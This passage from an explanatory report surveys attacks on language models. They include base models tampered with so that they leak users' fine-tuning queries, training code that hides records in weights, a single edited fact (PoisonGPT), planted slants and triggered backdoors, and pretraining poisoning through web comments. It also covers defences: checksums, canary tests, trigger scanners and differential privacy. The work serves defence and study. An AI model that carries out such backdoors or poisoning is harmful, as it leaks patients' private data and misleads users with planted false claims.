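| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4% | 43.3% | 29.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.7% | 49.2% | 33.0% | 81.3% |

The tampered models did as well as the untampered ones on a standard knowledge test and slightly better on an instruction-following test, so ordinary quality checks would raise no suspicion.

In the more realistic test, the attacker did not know the opening words, so they tried up to 300 common ones and collected 2,000 replies for each word they kept. At best, they recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 private queries exactly. The list of common words came partly from Dolly, so the attacker had a little more help than a real one might. The attack also works without opening words. With 15,000 replies from Qwen2.5 7B, a version that used none recovered 41% of the queries, and the standard version recovered 40%.

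If the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, the share of private queries recovered from Qwen2.5 32B rose to 94.9%. That took 200 replies per private query, or a million in total. The attacker's list also contains many invented or partly correct queries, and it doesn't show which are real, although real ones tend to recur.

Keeping the name of the base model secret offers little protection. The publisher can train the base model to give a fixed answer to a nonsense question, then ask any chatbot that question to check whether it was built on that model. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B still gave the planted answer in 99% of replies, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 81%. Models without the planted answer never gave it.

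### Why the attack depends on the loss

Fine-tuning data for a chatbot consist of queries and answers. The developer can compute the loss on the answers alone, which is enough to teach the model to answer, or on the queries as well. Including the queries also trains the model to predict them, so it memorises them. Zhang and colleagues used version 0.15.1 of TRL, a popular open-source training library from Hugging Face, which included the queries in the loss by default.

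When Zhang and colleagues excluded the queries from the loss, the best-of-ten overlap for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 63.5% to 14.3%, lower than for an untampered model trained in the usual way. Some of the remaining overlap comes from the opening word, which the attacker supplies. This is the easiest effective defence in any of these studies, but it protects only the queries. If a hospital trains a model to write clinical letters, the private text is in the answers, which the loss has to include. Zhang and colleagues did not try to extract answers.

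The other defences they tried were less successful.

- **Asking the model for its training queries.** A tester who guessed at the wording of the secret instruction got a best-of-ten overlap of 37% from a tampered model and 23% from a clean one, which would be a useful warning. But when the publisher used a meaningless phrase as the secret instruction, the tester's version got only 22%, while the real phrase still got 48%.
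- **Training for longer.** More passes over the private data made the leak worse. In one run, the best-of-ten overlap rose from 23% after the first pass to 87% after the tenth. The low starting figure suggests that training for only one or two passes might help, although the main experiments all used five.
- **Changing how the model trains or runs.** LoRA and 8-bit compression made little difference. Nor did adding examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, because the attacker could ask again and discard the refusals.
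- **Differential privacy.** This stopped the extraction, with a best-of-ten overlap of about 3% to 4%, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 14% to between 1% and 5%. Accuracy collapsed even with an epsilon of 100, which guarantees almost nothing, so poorly chosen training settings may be partly to blame.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that most existing scanners for triggered backdoors would miss this one because the scanners look for triggers hidden in ordinary inputs, though the researchers did not test any scanners.

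### Malicious training code

Training code from outside gives an attacker more power than a base model does, because the code handles the private records directly. A user might run it on a computer with no internet connection, but the finished model still leaves that computer. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) shows how the code can hide records in the model.

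If the attacker can read the model's weights after training, the simplest way to hide data in them is to overwrite their last binary digits, which hardly affect accuracy. A network with 460,000 weights and 16 spare bits in each can hold 920,000 bytes, enough for about 900 small grey images. The training code can also hide data in the pattern of positive and negative weights, by adding a term to the loss that looks like a routine penalty against overfitting. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents with no loss of accuracy. Rounding the weights before release would erase data hidden in the last digits, but not in the signs.

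An attacker who sees only the model's top answers needs a different method. The code adds artificial inputs to the training data, with labels that encode the private records. With eight classes, each label carries three bits. The model memorises these labels, and the attacker later regenerates the same inputs, queries the model with them and reads the bits from its answers. Song and colleagues recovered 17 complete faces from a classifier that answers only "male" or "female". The method is slow, because a grey image of 50 by 50 pixels at full quality takes 20,000 one-bit answers.

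*A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) adapted the idea to membership, which takes far less information per person. Its code links each training record to a secret artificial input and makes the model memorise that input. To test whether a patient's record was in the data, the attacker queries the model with the linked input instead of the record. A first version, which mixed the artificial inputs with the real data, found only 52% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and badly damaged accuracy. After changes to the loss calculation and the network's structure, the attack found over 99% of members on average, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

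Standard membership tests gave almost the same results on tampered models as on clean ones, because the tests query the real records and the tampered models leak through other inputs. A hospital could run LiRA, one of these tests, on its model and get a reassuring score even though the model exposes every patient. Few users would find the tampering earlier by reading the code. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which more than 64% of participants, on average, admitted to using outside code without inspecting it.

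### Access and certainty compared

| Attack | What the attacker needs beforehand | Access to the finished model | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data traps (Feng and Tramèr) | Control of the base model, rough idea of the data | Weights | Dozens of records, many nearly exact |
| Single-record trap (Feng and Tramèr) | Control of the base model, the target record | Queries, with scores | Certain membership |
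| Altered loss on targets (Wen and colleagues) | Control of the base model, the target records | Queries, with probabilities | 13% to 96% of members at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Training on similar data (Liu and colleagues) | Control of the base model, similar data | Queries, with loss | 16% to 97% of members at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Reciting queries (Zhang and colleagues) | Control of the base model, common opening words | Text replies only | Up to 76% of queries, mixed with false ones |
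| Data hidden in weights (Song and colleagues) | Control of the training code | Weights | Up to 70% of 10,000 documents |
| Data hidden in labels (Song and colleagues) | Control of the training code | Top answer only | 17 faces |
| Linked secret inputs (Chen and Pattabiraman) | Control of the training code, the candidate record | Queries | Over 99% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate |

The figures come from different models and datasets, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Malicious code and traps are the most reliable because the attacker decides exactly where the data will go. The attack by Zhang and colleagues is less reliable on any one query. But a chatbot's owner has the most reason to fear it, because it works on fairly large language models, needs no special access, and doesn't require the attacker to know any private records in advance.

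### What a user can check

**Where the model and the code came from.** The original developer can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. A user who compares it with the checksum of the downloaded file will catch a tampered copy. Wen and colleagues recommend this but did not test it, so the case for it rests only on how checksums work. It doesn't help if the original developer is the attacker, or if the attacker can also replace the published checksum. In training code, the parts to read are those these attacks change: the loss calculation, the network's structure, any step that adds artificial training data, and anything that edits the weights after training. None of these studies measured how often a reader would spot the change.

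One check is **whether the training loss includes the users' queries**, which takes a few minutes to look up in the training settings. This is the best tested of the checks, although the test covered only one model and one dataset. It works against the model reciting queries, but it doesn't protect private answers, or plain documents such as letters and emails, where the loss covers the whole text.

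**A trial fine-tune with canaries.** A tampered base model can pass tests run before fine-tuning because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model cannot have memorised records it has never seen. The user can fine-tune both the suspect model and a trusted one on ordinary text that contains made-up patient records, called canaries, then compare how well a membership test finds those records in each. Nobody has tested this as a way to detect tampering, but Wen and colleagues' results suggest it would expose their attack. Their tampering raised the share of members found from 5% to 66%, even for details they had not targeted. With 20 canaries, the test would find about 13 instead of one, provided the canaries resembled the attacker's targets and appeared ten times each, as in the experiment.

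A clean result would be much weaker evidence. The secret instruction in Zhang and colleagues' attack can be a meaningless phrase that no tester would guess, a single-record trap responds only to its target, and Chen and Pattabiraman designed their attack to pass this kind of test. For data traps, the user can look for canaries in the weights by dividing the change in each unit's weights by the change in its bias. This check follows from how the traps work. It is simple for a small network but harder for a transformer, where each trap holds only one word or image patch.

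All of these attacks require the attacker to query the finished model or read its weights, so a model that stays inside the hospital is safe from an outside publisher unless its outputs leave the building. Keeping the weights private while offering a public service stops only the attacks that read them. Limiting the outputs helps somewhat. When Wen and colleagues had the service reveal only its five highest token probabilities, their attack found 45% of the targeted members instead of 87%, still far more than the 3% it found in an untampered model under the same limit. Returning only text would remove the probabilities that the attack uses, but it would not stop a model from reciting private queries. A cap on the number of requests might, though nobody has tested one. Since 15,000 replies were enough to recover about 2,000 private queries, the cap would have to be far below that and apply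 across all the accounts that one attacker could open.

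## Checking whether a model has been made to spread false claims

Attackers who can plant training data or tamper with a base model can make the model spread false claims as well as expose private records. Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers patients' questions about medicines, and someone has tampered with the model so that it recommends a dangerous dose. How the hospital should look for the problem depends on when the false claim appears.

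Some false claims appear only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase in the user's message. The model answers correctly without the trigger, so ordinary test questions won't expose them and the tester has to find it. Other false claims appear whenever someone asks about a certain subject. These reach far more people, and a tester can see them without a secret phrase, but has to ask about the right subject and know the correct answer. In intermediate cases, the trigger is an everyday topic, such as a politician or a company, and the model gives slanted answers whenever it comes up.

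### Changing one fact in the weights

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, showing how little an attacker has to change. It uploaded the edited model, which it called PoisonGPT, to a public model-sharing site under a name one letter different from that of the real developer, EleutherAI.

The company used a published editing method called ROME, which treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents the subject, by a matrix of weights W, and the result carries information about the subject to later layers. The editor works out a result v that would make the model give the false answer, then replaces W with

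W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

Multiplying this out gives W′k = v, so the subject now leads to the false answer. The editor chooses u so that the change affects other subjects as little as possible.

The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, because the benchmark has no questions about the Moon, the subject of the edited fact. Even a broad knowledge test might contain only one question on that fact, or none. Comparing the file's checksum with the original developer's would have immediately shown that the file had been changed.

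### Slanted answers on chosen topics

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2022) trained models to put a positive or negative slant on any text that mentions a chosen name. To train a news summariser this way, they used a second model to rate the sentiment of its summaries. When an article contained the name, training rewarded the summary for matching the article and for having the intended sentiment. The summaries stayed accurate enough to score well on the usual quality metrics, which do not measure slant.

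Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied how a developer could deliberately slant a model before publishing it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to give biased answers about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, and had another model rate how negative the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. The most effective method, which used slanted answers written by GPT-4, raised the average to as much as 0.48, and slanting only 5% of the training examples worked just as well. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

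Positive slants hardly worked. The best score was 0.10, probably because the original answers were already so favourable that they could hardly become more positive. A company that wants a chatbot to praise its products may therefore find it easier to make it criticise a competitor's.

The attack also works on newer models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods. Some make negative statements about one famous person. In the most successful model of each size, from 1 to 70 billion weights, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed this person were negative. The rate was at most 3% for prompts about other subjects. A search for an odd trigger word would find nothing, because users activate the behaviour by discussing the person.

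Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a more suitable test. The tester lists names that an attacker might care about, inserts each into the same texts, and checks whether any name changes the output in an unusual way. The test needs only the model's outputs, but it can detect only attacks that target names on the list.

### False claims in the training data

An attacker without access to a model may still be able to plant text that its developer will collect for training. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced one million of a model's 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which another language model wrote for about $5. Clinicians reviewed text from the poisoned and clean models without knowing which was which. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content,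 yet it matched the clean one on standard medical benchmarks.

Developers normally follow pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, with further training on examples of helpful and safe answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether this further training undoes the effects of four poisoning attacks. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then tuned the models as chatbots in two further stages.

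Three of the attacks used a trigger. The first made the model produce gibberish, and after tuning the model still did so for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. This attack survived tuning even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The second made the model repeat the private text in its prompt, and it also survived tuning. The third was supposed to make the model comply with harmful requests, but tuning removed that effect.

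The fourth attack needed no trigger. The poisoned text consisted of invented conversations that favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Texas is larger than California. After tuning, the poisoned models still preferred the planted answers more often than clean models did, including on questions worded differently from those in the training data. The test compared the probabilities a model assigned to two answers, so it doesn't measure how often a user would read the false claim. The models were also trained on only about 5% as much data as the full version of the model they imitated.

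### When 250 documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger datasets are not safer from triggered backdoors. The attacks above suggest the opposite because they used a fixed share of the training data. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger.

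The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, about a twentieth of their share for the smallest model. The researchers also fine-tuned a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, even as the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

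Souly and colleagues tested simple triggered behaviours. Their experiments do not show that 250 documents could make a chatbot assert any false claim, though the result is often quoted that way. They also did not check whether the backdoors planted in pretraining would survive chatbot training. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened one of these backdoors.

Broad shifts in what a model says seem to depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a target, such as Catholicism, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. These models began to name the target when asked about their favourites. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as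 well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, which is the same share.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) found a similar pattern for facts. They continued training four models on text about 52 subjects and varied the share of false statements.

| False statements in the added text | Questions on which the model preferred the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | over 55% |

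A likely reason for the difference is that clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so nothing in it counteracts the poisoned examples. A well-known fact appears in many clean documents, and each of them pulls the model back towards the true answer. If so, the attack's success depends on what share of the statements about a subject are false. An attacker would need a huge amount of text to change what a model says about aspirin, but perhaps very little for a rare drug that few websites discuss. Nobody has tested this directly in pretraining, since both studies used models that were already trained.

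Reading the training data may not reveal the problem either. Draganov and colleagues gave a filter a full description of their attack and, separately, had a model reword every answer, but neither defence was reliable. Questioning the finished models sometimes exposed the tampering, but worked less well when the behaviour needed a trigger.

### From a web comment to the training data

To poison pretraining, an attacker has to get text past the developer's filters. Earlier work focused on Wikipedia, but in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset. They instead studied the comment sections of ordinary websites and estimated, in three steps, the chance that a planted comment would reach the training data.

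1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comment sections on 3.4%.
2. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages, then ran the software that extracts the text. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. They ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality, and 5.5% survived all three.

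Multiplying the steps gives

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% = 0.13%

An attacker who tried to comment on pages picked at random from the archive would therefore need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into the training data. Automated software could make that many attempts. The actual number may be higher, because many sites require an account or block automated posts, and other developers' filters may be stricter. The researchers did not test the estimate by posting on real websites.

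The 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, so it cannot be compared directly with the 0.1% of tokens that Zhang and colleagues poisoned. Filtering removes most clean pages too, which raises the planted comments' share of the remaining pages. But the comments averaged only 37.5 words, a small part of most pages, which lowers their share of the tokens. Also, 250 comments might not be enough for a backdoor, because the documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were much longer.

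Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted claims, so a fluent false statement is more likely to survive rewriting than a crude backdoor.

The experiment used models of five sizes, pretrained on data that included text favouring one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. Each model was then fine-tuned on clean data to follow instructions. The table shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model did, when 0.1% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned.

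| Weights | Before instruction tuning | After | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models absorbed as much of the poison as the smaller ones, but tuning removed more of it. This is encouraging, but the differences were only one to three points, which are hard to distinguish from chance with 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies. The result also fits poorly with the earlier finding that planted preferences survived tuning in models of up to 7 billion weights. The two teams used different pretraining and tuning data, and neither tested a model near the size of today's leading chatbots, so it would be unwise to assume that tuning makes a large model safe.

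### Why direct questions mislead

Tian and Rizoiu (2026) show in *Misinformation without Triggers* that asking a model directly about a fact and checking its answer can exaggerate the damage or miss it. They compared direct questions with a game in which the answers lead to a decision.

1. Train one copy of a model on text that includes 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. Train another copy on the same text with the true capitals.
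2. Set out eight cards with names of cities, including the true capital and the false one.
3. Ask the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among a particular four of the cards.
4. Choose the card that best fits the seven answers, using a fixed rule that can correct one wrong answer.

The rule never changes, so any difference in the choices must come from the model's answers. Across eight models, those trained on false statements preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the models trained on true statements. The table shows four of the eight.

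| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital chosen in game, true training | Same, false training | Game accuracy, true training | Same, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

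Part of the gap arises because the rule corrects some errors, but the gap was already there in single answers. On a question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false side only 42% of the time after training on false statements, compared with about 28% after training on true ones. What it learned from statements like "the capital of France is Berlin" carried over only partly to a different kind of question.

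Counting only choices of the false capital would still understate the harm. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but only 10.3 of those points came from choosing the false capital more often. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the rule can choose a third city. Similarly, a hospital chatbot that has learned a false fact about one drug might, as a result, recommend a different wrong drug.

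Direct questions can also miss damage. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 tests. Yet these apparently unharmed facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. The false statements had reduced the true answer's lead in log-probability from 18.4 per token to 0.15, which left it only about 1.2 times as likely per token as the false answer. A tester who can see probabilities should record the size of the preference as well as which answer the model prefers.

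### A story that outlives its number

Tian and Rizoiu also tested a real piece of misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

The researchers trained a model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on unrelated text. They then asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. After training on the posts, the model claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with three after the corrected versions and one after unrelated text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the false number, 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a tester who searched for 183 would have missed more than half.

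A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Text that gave the correct number, 24, but described "arrests for arson" led the model to claim arrests in 58% of answers. Text that gave the number as 183 but correctly described charges never led it to claim arrests. The false story came from the wording, so checking only the figures would not have found it.

The number 183 also continued to affect decisions after the model rarely gave it as an answer. The researchers asked how many people police had charged and compared each answer with thresholds of 50 and 100, as a decision-maker might. As training continued, replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to three, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Many of these errors were not due to the posts, since the model trained on unrelated text was wrong 68 times. The model trained on the corrected posts was wrong 48 times.

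Correcting the answer doesn't necessarily repair the model either. When Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models on the true capitals, the models preferred the right answer in at least 96% of direct tests, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Clean models given the same extra training reached 88.4%. The experiment used one small model and three runs, and the damage was far milder when the original training data had also included the true statements. Still, a hospital that corrects a false claim should repeat the whole test, including the tasks, not just the original question.

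### Matched controls and realistic tasks

These findings suggest that the hospital could test its chatbot better by asking about the claim in several ways, then setting tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it, such as writing a leaflet or choosing between two treatments. People who do not know which model wrote an answer should judge it.

The comparison needs a matched control, a model trained the same way except that truthful text of the same length replaces the suspect text. Without one, the tester can easily blame poisoning for changes that any extra training would cause. For example, one model's score on a general knowledge test fell 4.4 percentage points after training on false capitals. But the score of a model trained on the true capitals fell almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference could be chance. A second truthful model, trained with different random settings, shows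 how often two clean models disagree.

Hughes and colleagues report that models with a planted slant scored up to 10 points differently from matched clean models on TruthfulQA, a standard test of common misconceptions, while scores on other benchmarks barely moved. The slanted models tended to score higher, so a tester who looked only for falling scores would have missed the change.

A hospital that fine-tunes its own model can train the control models itself, but one that downloads a finished chatbot usually has to compare it with an earlier version or a similar model from another developer. Differences in their answers may then have causes other than tampering, so the comparison can show which answers need checking but cannot prove that anyone tampered with the model.

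### Checking claims against a knowledge graph

Testers can examine only a limited number of answers by hand, so Alber and colleagues built an automatic check based on a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as two terms and the relation between them, such as (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes). Software picks out the medical claims in an answer, puts them in this form and looks for each one in the graph. If a claim has no match, the software flags the answer as possible misinformation.

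The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, an average of the share of harmful passages caught and the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about 80% of the flagged passages were harmful. Harmful answers are probably rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

This method does not depend on how the false claim got into the model and needs no access to the weights, but it can only check facts that the graph covers. It would flag a correct statement about a new drug until someone updated the graph, and it would not flag an answer that left out a treatment's risks if every statement in it was true. A graph would have to distinguish between arrests and charges to catch the bushfire story, and it could not represent opinions about which company makes better aircraft.

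### Scanning for hidden triggers

None of these tests is likely to find a false claim that appears only after a secret phrase. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that searches for such phrases in models whose weights the tester can read. It looks for three signs of a backdoor, and the tester does not need to know the phrase or its effect beforehand.

The most useful sign of a backdoor is that the model has memorised examples used to plant it. When a tester enters only the special markers that normally begin a conversation, a backdoored model often produces parts of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) builds on the extraction attacks that recover ordinary training text. The second sign is that a trigger draws the model's attention (the mechanism that determines how much each token affects the output) away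 from the rest of the prompt and makes the output far more predictable. The third is that part of a trigger, or a misspelled version, often works too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects memorised text, picks out fragments that recur, tests each one for these signs, and ranks them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

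Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same response. False claims are harder to detect because they can take many forms. The scanner also cannot test a chatbot that is available only as an online service. Triggers defined by meaning are another problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responds to obsessive interest in a fictional series. Of 512 outputs generated without a prompt, only one was related to the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor.

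Other methods have similar gaps. Hughes and colleagues tested the real trigger and about 24,000 other tokens one by one, and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. The tester must know what behaviour to look for, and the method fails when many harmless tokens have the same effect. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the models. However, the study used only two small models, and an attacker could train a model to evade the check. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the hidden behaviour and tried to work out triggers based on meaning. They succeeded with simple examples but failed with more realistic ones.

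If a scanner finds a trigger phrase, the hospital has strong evidence of tampering, because it can put the phrase in a prompt and check how the model responds. A clean scan is much weaker evidence that the model is sound, and it provides no evidence about false claims that the model makes without a trigger.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attract few human readers, the project suggested that their real purpose might be to feed AI models.

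In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a leading question, and with a request worded as if by someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

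Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem. In their audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. The chatbots mainly referred to these sites when asked about obscure claims that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited the network because their searches found little else, not because anyone had successfully manipulated the models. The two audits used different questions and chatbots, and NewsGuard's leading questions probably raised its rate.

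The critics have the better explanation for the answers that link to the network. A current link usually means that the chatbot found the article through a web search, which requires no poisoned training data. But their audit does not rule out an effect on training. Subjects that reliable outlets ignore lack reliable coverage in training data as well as in search results, and if the success of poisoning depends on the share of false statements about a subject, these subjects would be the easiest to poison.

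To test for this, investigators would need to ask the same questions with web search switched off. If a chatbot still repeated a claim, they could compare the chatbot with a version trained before the network published the claim, or search the training data if the developer has released it. Even a claim found in the training data might have come from another site, since the network mostly republishes material from elsewhere.

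Cleaning the training data would not stop a chatbot from finding false articles online, and filtering the search results is difficult. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three detectors that judge text by how predictable it is to a language model. None had an AUC above 0.68. The planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so removing awkward writing would have discarded the genuine posts and kept the false ones.

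## Training with differential privacy

Passing any of the earlier tests shows only that one particular attack failed. A hospital that also wants a limit on attacks nobody has tried yet can train its model with differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to training that no single record can change the result much. This limit is mathematically proven to hold for every attack, however much the attacker knows.

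### The definition

Take two datasets that are identical except that one contains a certain patient's record and the other does not. A training procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The result can be the finished model or anything an attacker works out from it, such as a verdict on whether the patient was in the data. Epsilon (ε) limits how much more likely the record can make any result. With an epsilon of 1, the factor is at most 2.7. With an epsilon of 8, it is nearly 3,000.

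Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure. A procedure that publishes one of 10,000 patients' records at random satisfies the definition with an epsilon of 0 and a δ of 1 in 10,000, although it always exposes somebody. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) therefore recommends a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records.

The guarantee describes the training procedure, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished weights.

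### How DP-SGD works

Abadi and colleagues also developed differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the standard way to train a neural network under this definition. It changes ordinary training as follows.

1. Build each batch by including every record with the same small probability, independently of the others.
2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch. If its overall length, across all the weights, exceeds a cap C, shrink it to length C.
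3. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every number in the total, and divide by the batch size.
4. Adjust the weights using this noisy average.
5. Update a running total of the privacy spent, and stop before it exceeds the budget.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

clipped gradient = gradient / max(1, length of gradient / C)

noisy average = (sum of clipped gradients + noise of spread σC) / batch size

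Clipping is necessary because an unusual record can have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise could be sure to hide it. The noise then obscures the influence that remains. Suppose the cap is 1, σ is 1 and the batch holds 1,000 patients. One patient can shift the total by at most 1 in any direction, about as much as the noise does. If all 1,000 patients' gradients point the same way, they can shift it by up to 1,000, and the noise has little effect. The model can therefore learn what patients have in common while learning little about any one of them.

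Random batches strengthen privacy because an attacker does not know which steps used a given patient's record. If each batch contains 1% of the data, most steps do not use that record and reveal nothing about it. The privacy loss per step is roughly proportional to the fraction of the data in each batch.

The developer needs a running total of the privacy loss because an attacker can combine small leaks from thousands of steps. A tighter calculation can give a much lower total for the same training. For 10,000 steps with 1% batches, a σ of 4 and a δ of 1 in 100,000, the best earlier method gave an epsilon of 9.34, while Abadi and colleagues' method gave 1.26. Under their method, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long about doubles it.

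Nobody knows how to calculate a useful limit on how far one record can move a model's finished weights. Training normally and then adding noise to those weights would be simpler, but enough noise to cover the worst case would ruin the model.

### From epsilon to attack success

A membership test either flags a patient or does not. If "the test flags the patient" is the result in the definition, its probability with the record is the true-positive rate and its probability without the record is the false-positive rate. So

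true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

When epsilon is large, the right-hand side can exceed 100%. A second limit, which follows from the same definition, then applies:

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate − δ)

The table gives the lower of the two limits, ignoring δ. The last column shows how often an attacker can be right about an even mix of members and non-members.

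| Epsilon | Most members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Same, at 1% | Most correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 55% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An epsilon of 1 gives strong protection. If 1 in 100 of the people an attacker tests is in the training data, a positive result can raise the chance that a given person is in it from 1% to only about 2.7%. An epsilon of 8 guarantees almost no protection.

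But the table can make a guarantee look weaker than it is. The US Census Bureau reported an epsilon of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, with a δ of 1 in 10 billion, and that pair of numbers permits an almost perfect attack. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, analyzed the fuller guarantee from which the Bureau had calculated the pair. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that guarantee limits attacks as strictly as an epsilon of 4.25 would, so an attacker could find at most about 70% of members. The two epsilons differ because bell-curve noise very occasionally gives an extremely revealing result, and when δ is tiny, epsilon must be large enough to cover those rare cases.

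DP-SGD uses the same kind of noise. If a procedure adds such noise just once, the exact limit is

true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

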